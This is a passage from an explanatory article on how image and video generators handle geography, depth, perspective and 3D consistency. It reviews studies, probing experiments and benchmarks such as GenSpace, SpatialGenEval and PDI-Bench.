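When a program grouped the states by this distance, neighbouring states often ended up together. FLUX.1-schnell's images of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one group, and those of Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont were in another. Beneduce and colleagues see this as implicit geographic structure. It shows that the generators give states a regional look, but they could do that without a map. Arizona and New Mexico will resemble each other if both names produce images of desert. The New England group also contains West Virginia, hundreds of kilometres away, and the program grouped Stable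 Diffusion's images of Washington State with those of Georgia and Ohio. Appearance is a poor guide to distance in reality too. Among the real photos in Tan's benchmark, the rank correlation between how far apart two cities are and how different they look was only 0.18.

FLUX.1-schnell gave the small US state capitals of Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European architecture, and Stable Diffusion drew Olympia, Washington, with buildings in an ancient Greek style. Beneduce and colleagues suggest sparse training images or ambiguous names as causes. The prompts gave the city without its state, so a person might also think of Greece on reading "Olympia". But Frankfort and Montpelier are spelled differently from Frankfurt and Montpellier, and the generators seem to have confused them with these more famous cities. The generators apparently identify a place by its name, so a similar name can result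 in architecture from the wrong continent.

The prompt "USA" mostly produced dense city streets, although the same models drew deserts and mountain roads when the prompt named a state that has them. For FLUX.1-schnell, the closest state to "USA" was New Jersey, at a distance of 332, and the furthest was Hawaii, at 2,595. For Stable Diffusion, Illinois was closest, at 414, and Arizona furthest, at 3,353. Beneduce and colleagues describe the result as a metropolitan stereotype, but that description is incomplete. California and Florida are among the most urban states, yet they rank 46th and 48th out of 50 in closeness to FLUX.1-schnell's "USA". The model's default seems to be a city in the Midwest or Northeast.

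The right mix of images is hard to determine. Most Americans live in metropolitan areas, so a set of images in proportion to population would also consist mainly of towns and cities. The study used no real photographs, so it measures how the generated images relate to each other, not how accurately they depict real places.

### Why coordinates in a prompt do so little

Coordinates added only 0.004 in Tan's test, even though they specify a place without the ambiguity of names. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the way models read them. A coordinate in a prompt is a string of characters that does not explicitly encode which places are close together. For example, the latitudes 40.7999 and 40.8000 are 11 metres apart but share only their first three characters, while 40.7999 and 41.7999 are 111 kilometres apart but differ in a single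 digit. Two streets in the same city usually share the leading digits, so a generator would have to learn how the third or fourth decimal place relates to what a street looks like.

Models can learn to handle coordinate strings. *GPSBench* (2026) tests language models on GPS coordinates, and GPT-5.1 answered 99.9% of its distance and compass-bearing questions correctly. Mistral Small, a weaker model, scored 75% on distance and 47% on bearing. But calculating the distance between two points does not require knowing what is at either one. An image generator needs a link between the coordinates and the appearance of the place, which web captions rarely supply.

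*Spatially-Weighted CLIP for Street-View Geo-localization* (2026) hints at what would help. Its CLIP-style model learns to match street photos with captions that include their coordinates. According to the paper, the model learns spatial relationships mainly from the training signal, and the written digits are secondary. Ordinary training treats every caption except the right one as equally wrong. This version gives partial credit for captions of nearby places, and the credit shrinks with distance.

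### Training a generator on coordinates

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GPS as a Control Signal for Image Generation*, specified locations with coordinates instead of text. They collected GPS-tagged photos from Flickr, 501,592 from Manhattan and 315,306 from Paris, and continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each city. A small added network takes the longitude and latitude, scaled to run from −1 to 1 across the city, and converts them into waves of ten different frequencies. Nearby points have almost the same values on the slow waves and differ on the fast ones, so the input encodes closeness. The network's output is combined with the encoded caption, and the denoiser can use both.

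Feng and colleagues trained a separate model to score how well an image fits a location, and used CLIP to score how well it fits the text. They tested 1,292 random pairs of text and location.

| Source of the image | Fit to the text | Fit to the location |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, text only | 29.13 | 1.21 |
| Stable Diffusion, text and street address | 26.65 | 4.25 |
| GPS-trained model, text and coordinates | 27.88 | 8.15 |
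| GPS-trained model, coordinates only | – | 13.71 |
| Training photo taken nearest the location | 18.77 | 13.66 |

Given only coordinates, the GPS-trained model produced images that fitted the location as well as a real photo from the nearest spot did. It also combines text and coordinates sensibly. For the prompt "superman", it generates a statue or a painting at the coordinates of the Museum of Modern Art and a person in costume at those of Times Square.

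Ordinary Stable Diffusion had not trained on these photos, so its deficit may be partly due to a lack of pictures of Manhattan and Paris rather than to coordinates. To control for this, Feng and colleagues trained another version on the same photos, with the street address as text instead of numerical coordinates. The two versions matched the text about equally well, but the version with coordinates matched the location much better. This supports the idea that the format of the coordinates was the obstacle in Tan's test, although Tan's generators also lacked the dense local photos.

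The GPS-trained model must at least store which kinds of picture belong to which spot in Manhattan, but it could do this with a long list of spots and their typical views, without a spatial model. With roughly 8,500 training photos per square kilometre, almost any location in the busier districts has training photos close by. A stricter test would withhold all photos of one neighbourhood and check whether the model could work out its streets from the surrounding ones. The published scores do not include such a test.

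A GPS tag records where the photographer stood but not which way the camera pointed, so a model may learn that photos from a certain corner show a church, a bank or a park without learning that the church is across the street from the bank.

### Landmarks in three dimensions from GPS tags

For single landmarks, Feng and colleagues recovered the missing direction with a simple assumption: a tourist who photographs a monument points the camera at it. If the monument stands at (x₀, y₀) and the photographer at (x, y), the direction from the monument to the photographer is

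α = arctan((x − x₀) / (y − y₀))

A visitor 50 m east and 50 m north of the Arc de Triomphe is at an angle of 45 degrees from the monument and should see its north-eastern side. Feng and colleagues rounded these angles to steps of 10 degrees and trained one generator per landmark, each on 1,174 to 2,967 photos, with the angle as an input.

They then generated images for all 36 angles and had a classifier, trained on the same tourist photos, guess the angle of each. It matched the requested angle for 22.4% of the images, against 3.1% for ordinary Stable Diffusion and 2.8% for random guessing. This measure is strict because it counts an image as wrong if it is 10 degrees off, or if it shows the Washington Monument from a different side that looks the same. There is also no score for real photographs, so it is unclear how well a perfect generator would do. Still, the result shows that a generator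 can learn roughly how a building looks from different sides using noisy GPS tags.

The next step used these generators to build 3D models. It starts with a NeRF, a small network that stores the colour and density of every point in a volume and can render it from any camera position. A program renders the volume from a random direction, adds noise to the picture and has the angle-trained generator estimate that noise. The difference between the estimated and actual noise indicates how to change the picture to look more like a photo from that angle. The program adjusts the volume accordingly and repeats the process 10,000 times.

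Thirty-six people rated how well the results for six landmarks matched real tourist photos, on a scale of 1 to 5. The new models averaged 3.45. Models made the same way from ordinary Stable Diffusion, with direction given only by phrases such as "side view", averaged 2.09. A conventional reconstruction from the photos averaged 1.36, mainly because the software worked out the camera positions and angles for only three of the six sites.

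Every view of a finished monument is rendered from the same volume, so the views would be consistent in 3D whatever the generator had learned. The relevant evidence is the gap between 3.45 and 2.09. A generator that drew every side of the Statue of Liberty as the front would push the volume towards a statue with several faces, a known fault of this method. Training on angles reduced this fault. But each generator covers one monument and is given the viewing angle, and none contains any information about how far the Arc de Triomphe is from the Eiffel Tower.

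### Latitude and longitude inside a network

An ordinary generator might store something like coordinates internally even if it can't use coordinates given in a prompt. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for this in Meta's Llama 2 language models. They fed the models the names of tens of thousands of places, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from a weighted sum of those activations.

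The table below shows their results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe explains, and perfect predictions would score 1. The other two columns give an error that accounts for local density. For each place, it is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions would score 0.5 on this measure.

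| Places | R² | Error, all regions in training | Error, region held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country, US state or New York borough left out entirely, then tested them on places there. This checks whether the model encodes only that Lyon is in France, while the probe learns by itself that French places lie near 46 degrees north. The errors grew but stayed well below 0.5 for the world and the United States. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself stores spatial features, and note that a hierarchy of regions could still explain the result.

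New York City is the most relevant case for streets, and the error there was close to chance when a borough was held out. The smaller Llama models did worse on the city (R² of 0.219 for the smallest), and Gurnee and Tegmark expected that large enough models could eventually form detailed spatial models of single cities. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a probe that can follow curved patterns in the activations to their US data, but it also used Llama 2, in its smallest version.

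Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on an image generator. The closest work is *GeoCLIP* (2023), which estimates where a photo was taken by matching it with GPS coordinates. It builds on CLIP, so a user can enter a word instead of a photo, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the same CLIP text encoder. GeoCLIP passes the encoded word through two added layers and compares the result with locations around the globe to map how well each one fits a word such as "Desert". However, the paper presents these maps as illustrations and doesn't score them, and the added layers were trained on photos with known locations. Those layers may have supplied the geography, with CLIP contributing only what a desert looks like.

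A proper test would involve running the names of streets and neighbourhoods through a generator's text encoder, recording the denoiser's activations as it generates the images, and training a probe to predict coordinates from those activations, with whole cities held out of training. If the probe succeeded, researchers could shift the encoded coordinates a few hundred metres east and check whether the image changed to show the street that is actually there. Tan's results suggest that a probe of the 2024 generators would recover the city but little about the street.

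## Depth inside image generators and perspective errors in their pictures

Nobody seems to have searched an image generator for map coordinates, but several teams have searched for depth, a much smaller part of a spatial model. A depth map covers one view and leaves out whatever lies behind the nearest surface. In 2023, researchers found depth information in the activations of Stable Diffusion. The same year, another team showed that the perspective and shadows in pictures from Stable Diffusion and similar generators differ enough from those in photographs that a program can often recognize the generated pictures by these cues alone. Later work has found signs of both the internal depth information and the perspective and shadow differences in newer generators.

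### Reading depth from activations

To make pictures with matching depth maps for their probes, Chen and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each, then ran MiDaS, a program that estimates depth from a single picture, on each one. Another program, TRACER, marked the main object in each image. They threw out images that were offensive, garbled or flat (comic art, for example) or had no clear main object. Of the 617 that remained, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

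Stable Diffusion's denoiser has 16 layers in which patches of the image exchange information. Each layer outputs a grid of cells, each holding 320 to 1,280 numbers. The depth probe estimates each cell's depth as a weighted sum of its numbers. It uses the same weights for all cells, so it can't simply learn that the bottom of a picture is usually near. Chen and colleagues enlarged the grid of estimates to the size of the image, and trained a separate probe for every layer and every denoising step.

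They scored depth by the root-mean-square difference between the probe's depth map and MiDaS's. For the main object they used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

| Source of the activations | Depth error | Overlap with the main object |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, step 5 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
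| Denoiser, step 15 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Denoiser with random weights, step 15, best result | 0.95 | 0.30 |

A probe on the trained denoiser has about half the depth error of a probe on one with random weights. If the random-weight probe does little better than guessing the average depth, the trained-network probe accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation in depth.

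Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. At step 2, a probe could already outline the main object, while TRACER found nothing in the noisy picture decoded at that step. In one example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, but MiDaS could not do so until step 11. The autoencoder's poor scores at step 5 indicate that the noisy latent image contains almost no depth information that a simple probe can read, so the denoiser must compute it.

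Chen and colleagues shifted the main object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in images 512 pixels wide, and changed the activations to match in only the first five steps. In 1,855 trials, the object in the new picture overlapped with the requested outline by a median of 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the picture had not changed. The same experiment with depth maps, on activations in the first three steps, cut the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. So the network uses the depth information, although the pictures followed the edits only in part.

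Chen and colleagues also inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further back. The pictures then showed a second object that looked more distant as its depth increased. This worked in a handful of hand-made examples, but they had shrunk the distant objects in the map themselves to respect perspective, so the examples don't show that the network applies that rule by itself.

The experiment's interventions slide a depth map sideways as if it were a flat picture. In the earlier example of the two towers, that would move both by the same number of pixels, whereas walking west would move tower A three times as far as tower B in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that pictures follow a depth map, but not that the network can work out how the map changes when the camera moves.

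MiDaS also outputs inverse distance, which compresses everything far away into a narrow range. A chair at 2 m and one at 3 m differ by 0.17 on that scale (1/2 − 1/3), while the towers, at 100 m and 300 m, differ by 0.007. In a picture with anything in the foreground, a probe could get the towers' distances wrong with almost no effect on its score.

### Shadows, supports and right angles

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, extended the search to other properties of a scene. They used real photographs annotated by people or sensors and asked yes-or-no questions about two regions of a photograph, such as whether one is further away than the other or is the other's shadow.

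For Stable Diffusion, Zhan and colleagues added noise to the photograph, ran the denoiser on it and averaged the activations over each region. A linear classifier then predicted the answer from the difference between the two averages. They picked the best layer and noise level on one set of images and tested the classifier on another. They ran the same test on DINOv2, on OpenCLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and on VQGAN, an older image generator.

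The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), as percentages. An AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one further away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
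| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does one support the other? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are their planes perpendicular? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Stable Diffusion scored 99.6 for depth, only slightly above the 99.2 of a model trained on captions. The question was easy, since Zhan and colleagues only used pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. In a photograph of a room, things low in the frame are usually nearer, so activations that encode a region's height in the frame could be enough to answer many of the questions. Testing a network with random weights would have shown how much such shortcuts contribute, but Zhan and colleagues compared only trained networks and guessing.

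The question about perpendicular planes is more informative, partly because a generator needs right angles to draw the corner of a building. Stable Diffusion had its largest lead on this question, which suggests that models learn something about the angles between surfaces from generating pictures that they don't learn from captions. Its score was still well below its score for depth.

Zhan and colleagues note that a low score for hidden objects or materials could mean that the network doesn't encode the property well, or that it encodes the property in a form a linear classifier can't read.

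### Probes on newer models

In *Geometry Without Coordinates*, Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn laser scans of street scenes into depth maps and maps of labelled objects. They then used a linear probe to predict the class of each scanned point, such as road or car, from the model's activations. The predictions overlapped with the true classes by about 23% on average, compared with 3.5% when the probe received random numbers with the same mean and spread as the activations. Chen and colleagues instead used a network with random weights as their baseline.

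The activations clearly contain information about the scene, but this is little evidence about ordinary image generators, because Doğan and colleagues trained the retrained network on depth maps and it receives measured distances as input. Noise is also an easier baseline to beat than a network with random weights, because an untrained network still preserves some of its input's layout and noise has no layout.

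*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) provides better evidence on a more recent generator, FLUX.1-dev. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a separate decoder to read depth from its activations on photographs of rooms. The decoder's estimates were off by 12% on average, and 95% of pixels were within 25% of the measured depth. A version of DINOv3 that they retrained for the task did about equally well (94.5%). The decoder read activations from four denoising steps. When it read only the last one, the share of pixels within 25% fell to 82%, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that much of the layout appears early.

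The decoders in *MMDiff* have about 36 million parameters, though, while a linear depth probe has at most 1,280 weights. A decoder that large can do much of the depth estimation itself, and Akarken and colleagues did not repeat the test on an untrained FLUX. Their result shows that the activations are a good starting point for estimating depth, but not that FLUX stores a finished depth map. According to *The Camera Inside the Editor* (2026), several teams have also estimated depth and surface orientation with image editors that take written instructions, without training the editors for it. Researchers have probed video generators too, with tests that compare several frames.

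### Telling generated pictures by their geometry

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) studied finished pictures in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*. They collected 525,000 photographs of rooms and streets, used a program to caption them, and gave the captions to four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3, to produce a generated counterpart for each photograph.

Generated pictures often have telltale textures, which would make the test too easy. Sarkar and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels, then set aside the images that it got wrong or could not decide on. These hard images formed the main test. Three new classifiers had to sort them without access to the pixels, and each received only one kind of geometric information:

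- the perspective field, which gives, for every pixel, the direction that is up in the scene and the angle above or below the horizon
- the straight line segments in the image
- the outlines of objects and of their shadows

On the images that the pixel classifier could not decide on, its AUC was about 0.5, which is chance. The line classifier reached 0.82 on rooms, and the perspective classifier reached 0.84 on outdoor scenes. On a mix of rooms and outdoor scenes, the perspective and shadow classifiers each reached 0.80.

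Sarkar and colleagues trained the classifiers only on pictures from Kandinsky. The classifiers also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, which suggests that these generators deviate from photographs in similar ways. They worked on pictures from DeepFloyd only when their training included pictures from that generator. The line and perspective classifiers tended to flag the same pictures, while the shadow classifier often flagged different ones. A picture can therefore have plausible lines but shadows that are inconsistent with a single sun.

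This shows that generated pictures as a group differ from photographs in their geometry, but not that any particular picture breaks a rule of perspective. If a generator always drew streets from eye level, with the horizon at mid-height, each picture could have perfect perspective, and a classifier could still pick them out because real photographers hold their cameras at many angles. Sarkar and colleagues' outdoor photographs came from collections of driving and street-level imagery, which have their own regularities. In a supplementary test, simple statistics of the geometric cues were enough to tell generated pictures from photographs better than chance, so some of the signal probably comes from such regularities.

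Habits are unlikely to explain all of the classifiers' success. The trained classifiers did better than the simple statistics and held up on 1,000 recent photographs that the team gathered from social media and other sites. Sarkar and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most influenced a classifier. The maps highlighted real mistakes, such as ceilings and window grilles out of line with the walls, or two chairs with shadows from different light sources. However, those maps are selected examples, and nobody counted how many of the pictures contain a mistake.

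*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) gives more recent examples, also without counting how often the errors occur. It shows buildings from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a frame from OpenAI's video generator Sora, in which lines that are parallel on the building converge on different vanishing points. The paper describes the errors as small deviations in angle. To correct them, a person marks the right vanishing point and the building's outline, and a modified Stable Diffusion redraws that part.

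Sarkar and colleagues suspected that the problem lies in coordinating precise details across the whole width of an image, and speculated that more data would not fix it without a change in the design of generators. Repeating their test on generators from 2026 would help settle this, but no one seems to have published such a repeat.

### Asking for a particular layout

Since 2025, benchmarks have mostly tested whether a generator can produce a spatial arrangement that a prompt describes. This differs from what Sarkar and colleagues studied, because a picture with the chair on the wrong side of the table can still have correct perspective.

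For *GenSpace*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,800 prompts for new images and 1,800 instructions for editing existing ones. To score an image, software locates the objects, estimates their depth and orientation and the camera's settings, and rebuilds the scene as a cloud of 3D points. It then compares that scene with the request. An object facing within 30 degrees of the requested direction gets full marks, and one 45 degrees or more off gets none. For distances, an error of up to 33% gets full marks, and an error of 44% gets none. The table gives scores out of 100 for images generated in May 2025.

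| Request in the prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object beside, before or behind another, as the camera sees them | 46 | 63 | 95 |
| One object that faces a given way | 25 | 31 | 63 |
| One object seen from a given side | 34 | 40 | 59 |
| Two objects seen from a given side of one of them | 10 | 12 | 25 |
| One object beside, before or behind another, from the other object's point of view | 16 | 13 | 21 |
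| Two objects a given distance apart | 34 | 31 | 41 |
| One object at a given distance from the camera | 23 | 32 | 35 |

GPT-4o's image generator almost always got left and right correct from the camera's point of view, but often reversed them when the prompt took the point of view of an object in the scene. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the reversals to its tendency to draw objects facing the viewer. If a person in the picture faces the camera, something on that person's left belongs on the right side of the image, but GPT-4o often put it on the left.

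GPT-4o's distance score of 41 is lower than a generator could get by ignoring the requested distance. The prompts asked for gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 m. A generator that always left 1.2 m would get full marks for 1 m and 1.5 m and part marks for 2 m, or about 59 on average. Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that changing the number in the prompt had little effect on the picture.

The editing instruction closest to a test of a spatial model asks the generator to move the camera to the front, back, left or right of one object in a picture of several. GPT-4o scored highest of the seven systems tested, with 1.8 out of 100. The scoring is harsh because it multiplies the marks for separate conditions, so one failure can reduce the whole score to zero. Scores on the simpler tests are more forgiving, but their reliability varies. The software's verdicts matched human labels on 96% of images for positions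 seen from the camera, but on only 56% for arrangements such as "back to back".

*Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialGenEval, a benchmark of 1,230 prompts. Each prompt describes a scene in about 60 words, with ten requirements for things like the objects' colours, positions and relative sizes. A vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) then answers ten multiple-choice questions about the generated picture without seeing the prompt. Each question has five options, including "none", and an answer counts only if the model gives it in at least four of five attempts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

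| Subject of the question | Guessing | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev | GPT Image 1 | Seedream 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten subjects | 20 | 41 | 57 | 61 | 63 |
| Colours, shapes and materials | 19 | 53 | 74 | 74 | 80 |
| Position of an object | 20 | 32 | 50 | 53 | 57 |
| Relative size or number | 20 | 19 | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| Which object partly hides another | 20 | 22 | 29 | 30 | 34 |

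ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 was the best of 23 generators, but it barely beat guessing on the last two subjects. Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, is the cue that most directly shows which is nearer. Some of the shortfall may come from the judge, whose answers on this group of questions matched people's only 73% of the time, but that disagreement is too small to explain a score of 34.

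A generator could also fail because it misreads a long prompt. In SpatialGenEval, generators with stronger text encoders scored higher overall. But *GenOlympiad* (2026) provides evidence that misreading isn't the main cause of layout errors. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the generator's overall score on the benchmark's strict scale rose from 14.9 to 33.0, but its spatial and 3D reasoning improved very little. If misreading were the main cause, clearer prompts should have helped there too.

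Other results from 2026 suggest that image generators have been worse at layout than at other skills. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 96 on Sudoku but only 2 on spatial generation, where Nano Banana 2.0 led with 17. Building 3D information into the generator seems to help. The system in *SpatialFusion* (2026), which does this, scored above 70% on GenSpace's tests of which way objects face and from which side the camera sees them, compared with roughly 60% for GPT-4o.

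### Rough depth and exact perspective

A decoder could estimate depth from FLUX.1-dev's activations to within 12% on average, but the generator did poorly when asked to place objects at given distances or to hide one behind another. One reason for the mismatch is that depth order can be right even when perspective is wrong, as a worked example shows.

For example, a wall might run away from the camera at 45 degrees, with its near corner 20 m straight ahead and its far corner 30 m ahead and 10 m to the right. A ledge runs along the wall 2 m above the camera. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels from the earlier example, the near end of the ledge appears 100 pixels above the horizon, at the centre of the image. The far end appears 67 pixels above the horizon and 333 pixels to the right. If extended, the ledge would meet the horizon 1,000 pixels to the right of the centre, as would every other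 ledge on the wall.

Now suppose the generator draws this ledge two degrees too flat. The far end is then 78 pixels above the horizon instead of 67, and the extended line meets the horizon at pixel 1,542 instead of 1,000, so the wall no longer has a single vanishing point. The misdrawn end implies a depth of 2 × 1,000 / 78.4 = 25.5 m, which is 15% too near. That is still behind the near corner at 20 m, so the picture shows correctly which end is further away. The error is also within the 25% margin of the test on FLUX.

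A depth probe could hardly detect such a slip. One of Chen and colleagues' probes with an error of 0.47 used a 16 × 16 grid, with each cell covering 32 × 32 pixels of the image. The slip is less than half a cell's width.

Chen and colleagues made their depth labels by running MiDaS on the generated pictures. MiDaS returns a depth map even for a picture of a wall whose ledges don't line up, and a probe that matches this map gets a good score. A probe could therefore score perfectly even if the pictures showed rooms that nobody could build.

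Zhan et al. and Akarken et al. avoided this problem by using real photographs, but these already have correct perspective. Their tests measure how well a network's activations reflect geometry that is present in its input. A generator that starts from noise has to produce that geometry, and a network that can represent correct perspective in a photograph can't necessarily do so.

Finally, a network may contain information that has only a weak effect on its output. The interventions show that Stable Diffusion uses its depth information, but the new pictures had an overlap score of only 0.69 with the requested outlines, where 1 would be a perfect match. Similarly, *StitchEdit* (2026) notes that models given depth as an extra input tend to ignore it unless their training or design forces them to use it.

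Okumura and colleagues have built a set of generated buildings with marked vanishing-point errors. To find where such errors arise, researchers could run a depth probe on a generator while it produces similar pictures. If the probe finds a flat wall in the early steps but the finished picture shows a crooked one, the error comes from later steps. If the probe already finds a crooked wall, the error is in the internal depth. Chen and colleagues found that changes after the first few steps no longer moved objects effectively, so the layout seems to be set early and the edges drawn afterwards. The later steps are therefore a plausible source of the errors, but the experiment has not been done.

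The size of the depth error also determines how accurately a generator could use its depth information to draw the scene after the camera moves. Suppose a generator placed tower B 255 m away instead of 300 m, an error of 15% like the one in the ledge. After the 50 m walk to the west, reprojection would put B at pixel 363 instead of 333. B would still be correctly to the left of tower A, which is at pixel 500, but the 30-pixel error means the second view would not line up exactly with the first.

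## Consistency between the views of one generated video

Tower B's true distance makes the 30-pixel error in the last example easy to compute, but a generated video of an invented street has no true distances to compare with. To test whether its frames agree with one possible 3D scene, researchers estimate a scene from the frames and measure how badly the frames fit it.

### Estimating the scene from the clip

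Programs such as VGGT and Depth Anything 3 take the frames of a clip and output a depth map and a camera pose for each. The depth at pixel p in frame i then fixes a point in space, and reprojection gives the pixel p̂ where that point should appear in frame j:

p̂ = π(K(R · D_i(p) K⁻¹p + t))

Here D_i(p) is the estimated depth, K holds the focal length and the image centre, R and t are the rotation and shift from one camera to the other, and π is the division by distance in the pinhole rule. A tracking program follows the same point through the clip and finds it at pixel p′ in frame j. *VIGOR* (2026), which turns the disagreement into a reward signal for video generators, averages it over all N pairs of points and frames:

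E = (1/N) Σ ‖p̂ − p′‖

In the faulty clip of the two towers, for example, tower A is at pixel 0 in the first frame, 250 in the middle one and 500 in the last, while tower B is at 167, 250 and 667. If the software puts B at 300 m, reprojection from the first frame predicts pixel 333 in the last. B appears at 667, so the error is about 333 pixels for B, 0 for A and 167 on average.

However, the software is not given B's distance of 300 m. Using only the first and last frames, it could place B at 100 m, level with A, and both towers would fit those frames perfectly. The middle frame reveals the inconsistency, because a tower 100 m away should appear at pixel 417 in that frame, but the clip shows it at pixel 250. A test that compares only pairs of frames can therefore pass a clip even when no single scene could produce all its frames.

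Several benchmarks use some version of this calculation. *WBench* (2026) computes the displacement in pixels and also transfers the colours of one frame to the other, which detects flickering textures on a building whose shape is stable. WorldScore, an older benchmark, first reconstructs the scene with the mapping program DROID-SLAM, according to *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (2026). *VideoGPA* (2026) projects the recovered 3D points back into every frame and uses the error to sort clips into better and worse examples for training.

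### The size rule

A simpler test is to track one object's size. In a pinhole camera, an object of height H at distance Z appears h = fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels, so pixel height times distance stays constant as the object moves. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2 m object is 200 pixels tall at 10 m and must be 100 pixels tall at 20 m, a product of 2,000 in both cases. If a generator draws it 130 pixels tall at 20 m, the product is 2,600, and the object has in effect grown by 30%.

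*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PDI-Bench, a benchmark based on this rule. Its 28 prompts describe scenes such as a school bus driving away down a straight street or a train passing behind power poles. Six generators each made one clip per prompt, and 15 real clips of similar scenes from the stock footage site Pexels provide a baseline.

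The software first locates the object that the prompt names, and a program called SAM 2 outlines it in every frame, which gives its height in pixels. MegaSaM then estimates the depth maps and camera poses and places every pixel in one 3D space, so that the camera's movement no longer mixes with the object's. Finally, CoTracker3 follows points on the object, and the software looks up their 3D positions. From these data Wu and colleagues compute three errors:

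- The scale error is the change in the logarithm of h × Z since the first five frames. The object that grew by 30% has an error of ln(1.3) = 0.26, and one that shrank by the same factor would have the same error.
- The motion error rises when the object's centre accelerates abruptly or suddenly changes direction.
- The rigidity error compares the distances between pairs of points on the object with their distances at the start. It measures how much the ratios differ from each other, so it catches an object that wobbles like jelly but not one that grows evenly, which only the scale error can detect.

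The PDI score is a weighted sum of scale error (0.4), motion error (0.4) and rigidity error (0.2), so lower scores are better. Wu and colleagues made the commercial clips in April 2026 through consumer services, and used the fast versions of Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1.

| Source of the clips | Scale | Motion | Rigidity | PDI score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10–0.14 |
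| Seedance 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.29 |
| CogVideoX-3 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17–0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.26–0.72 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.26–1.08 |
| Sora | 1.68 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.27–1.48 |
| HunyuanVideo | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.31–1.60 |

Real video scored better than every generator, and its interval does not overlap with any of theirs. The order of the generators is much less certain, because only one of the 15 pairs of generators, Seedance 2.0 and HunyuanVideo, has intervals that do not overlap.

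The scale error makes up more than 80% of Sora's and HunyuanVideo's scores. Without it, all six generators would score between 0.12 and 0.19, and HunyuanVideo would move from last place to second. A few clips produce most of the effect, although Wu and colleagues speak of a "scale hallucination crisis". They classed four of Sora's 28 clips and four of HunyuanVideo's 28 as outliers. HunyuanVideo nearly matched real footage on objects that move straight towards or away from the camera (0.10 against 0.07), but it scored 2.41 on objects that pass behind something. Sora scored 0.22 on those and 2.13 on objects that turn a corner.

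Some of the errors are too large to be drawing mistakes. Sora's average scale error on turning objects was 4.87, which means that h × Z changed by a factor of about 130. No object of normal size can be drawn 130 times too tall in a frame of 512 pixels. More likely, the estimated depth collapsed or the software lost the object. When the outline disappears, the formula replaces the height of zero with a tiny constant, which makes the error very large. The object itself may have vanished from the clip, which would be a serious fault, but a different one from drawing it at the wrong size for its distance.

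The rule also assumes the object is rigid and fully visible, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Five of the prompts are about animals, including a leaping dolphin and an octopus waving its tentacles, whose height in the picture changes even when the video has no error.

Seven computer vision experts rated 105 of the clips for physical realism from 1 (best) to 10, and their average ratings put the generators in the same order as the PDI scores. But two pairs of generators were nearly tied, so a slightly different set of clips could have reversed the order within either pair. Seedance 2.0 received 2.96 and CogVideoX-3 received 2.97, while Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2 were also about 0.01 apart. The experts clearly preferred real video, which received 1.57.

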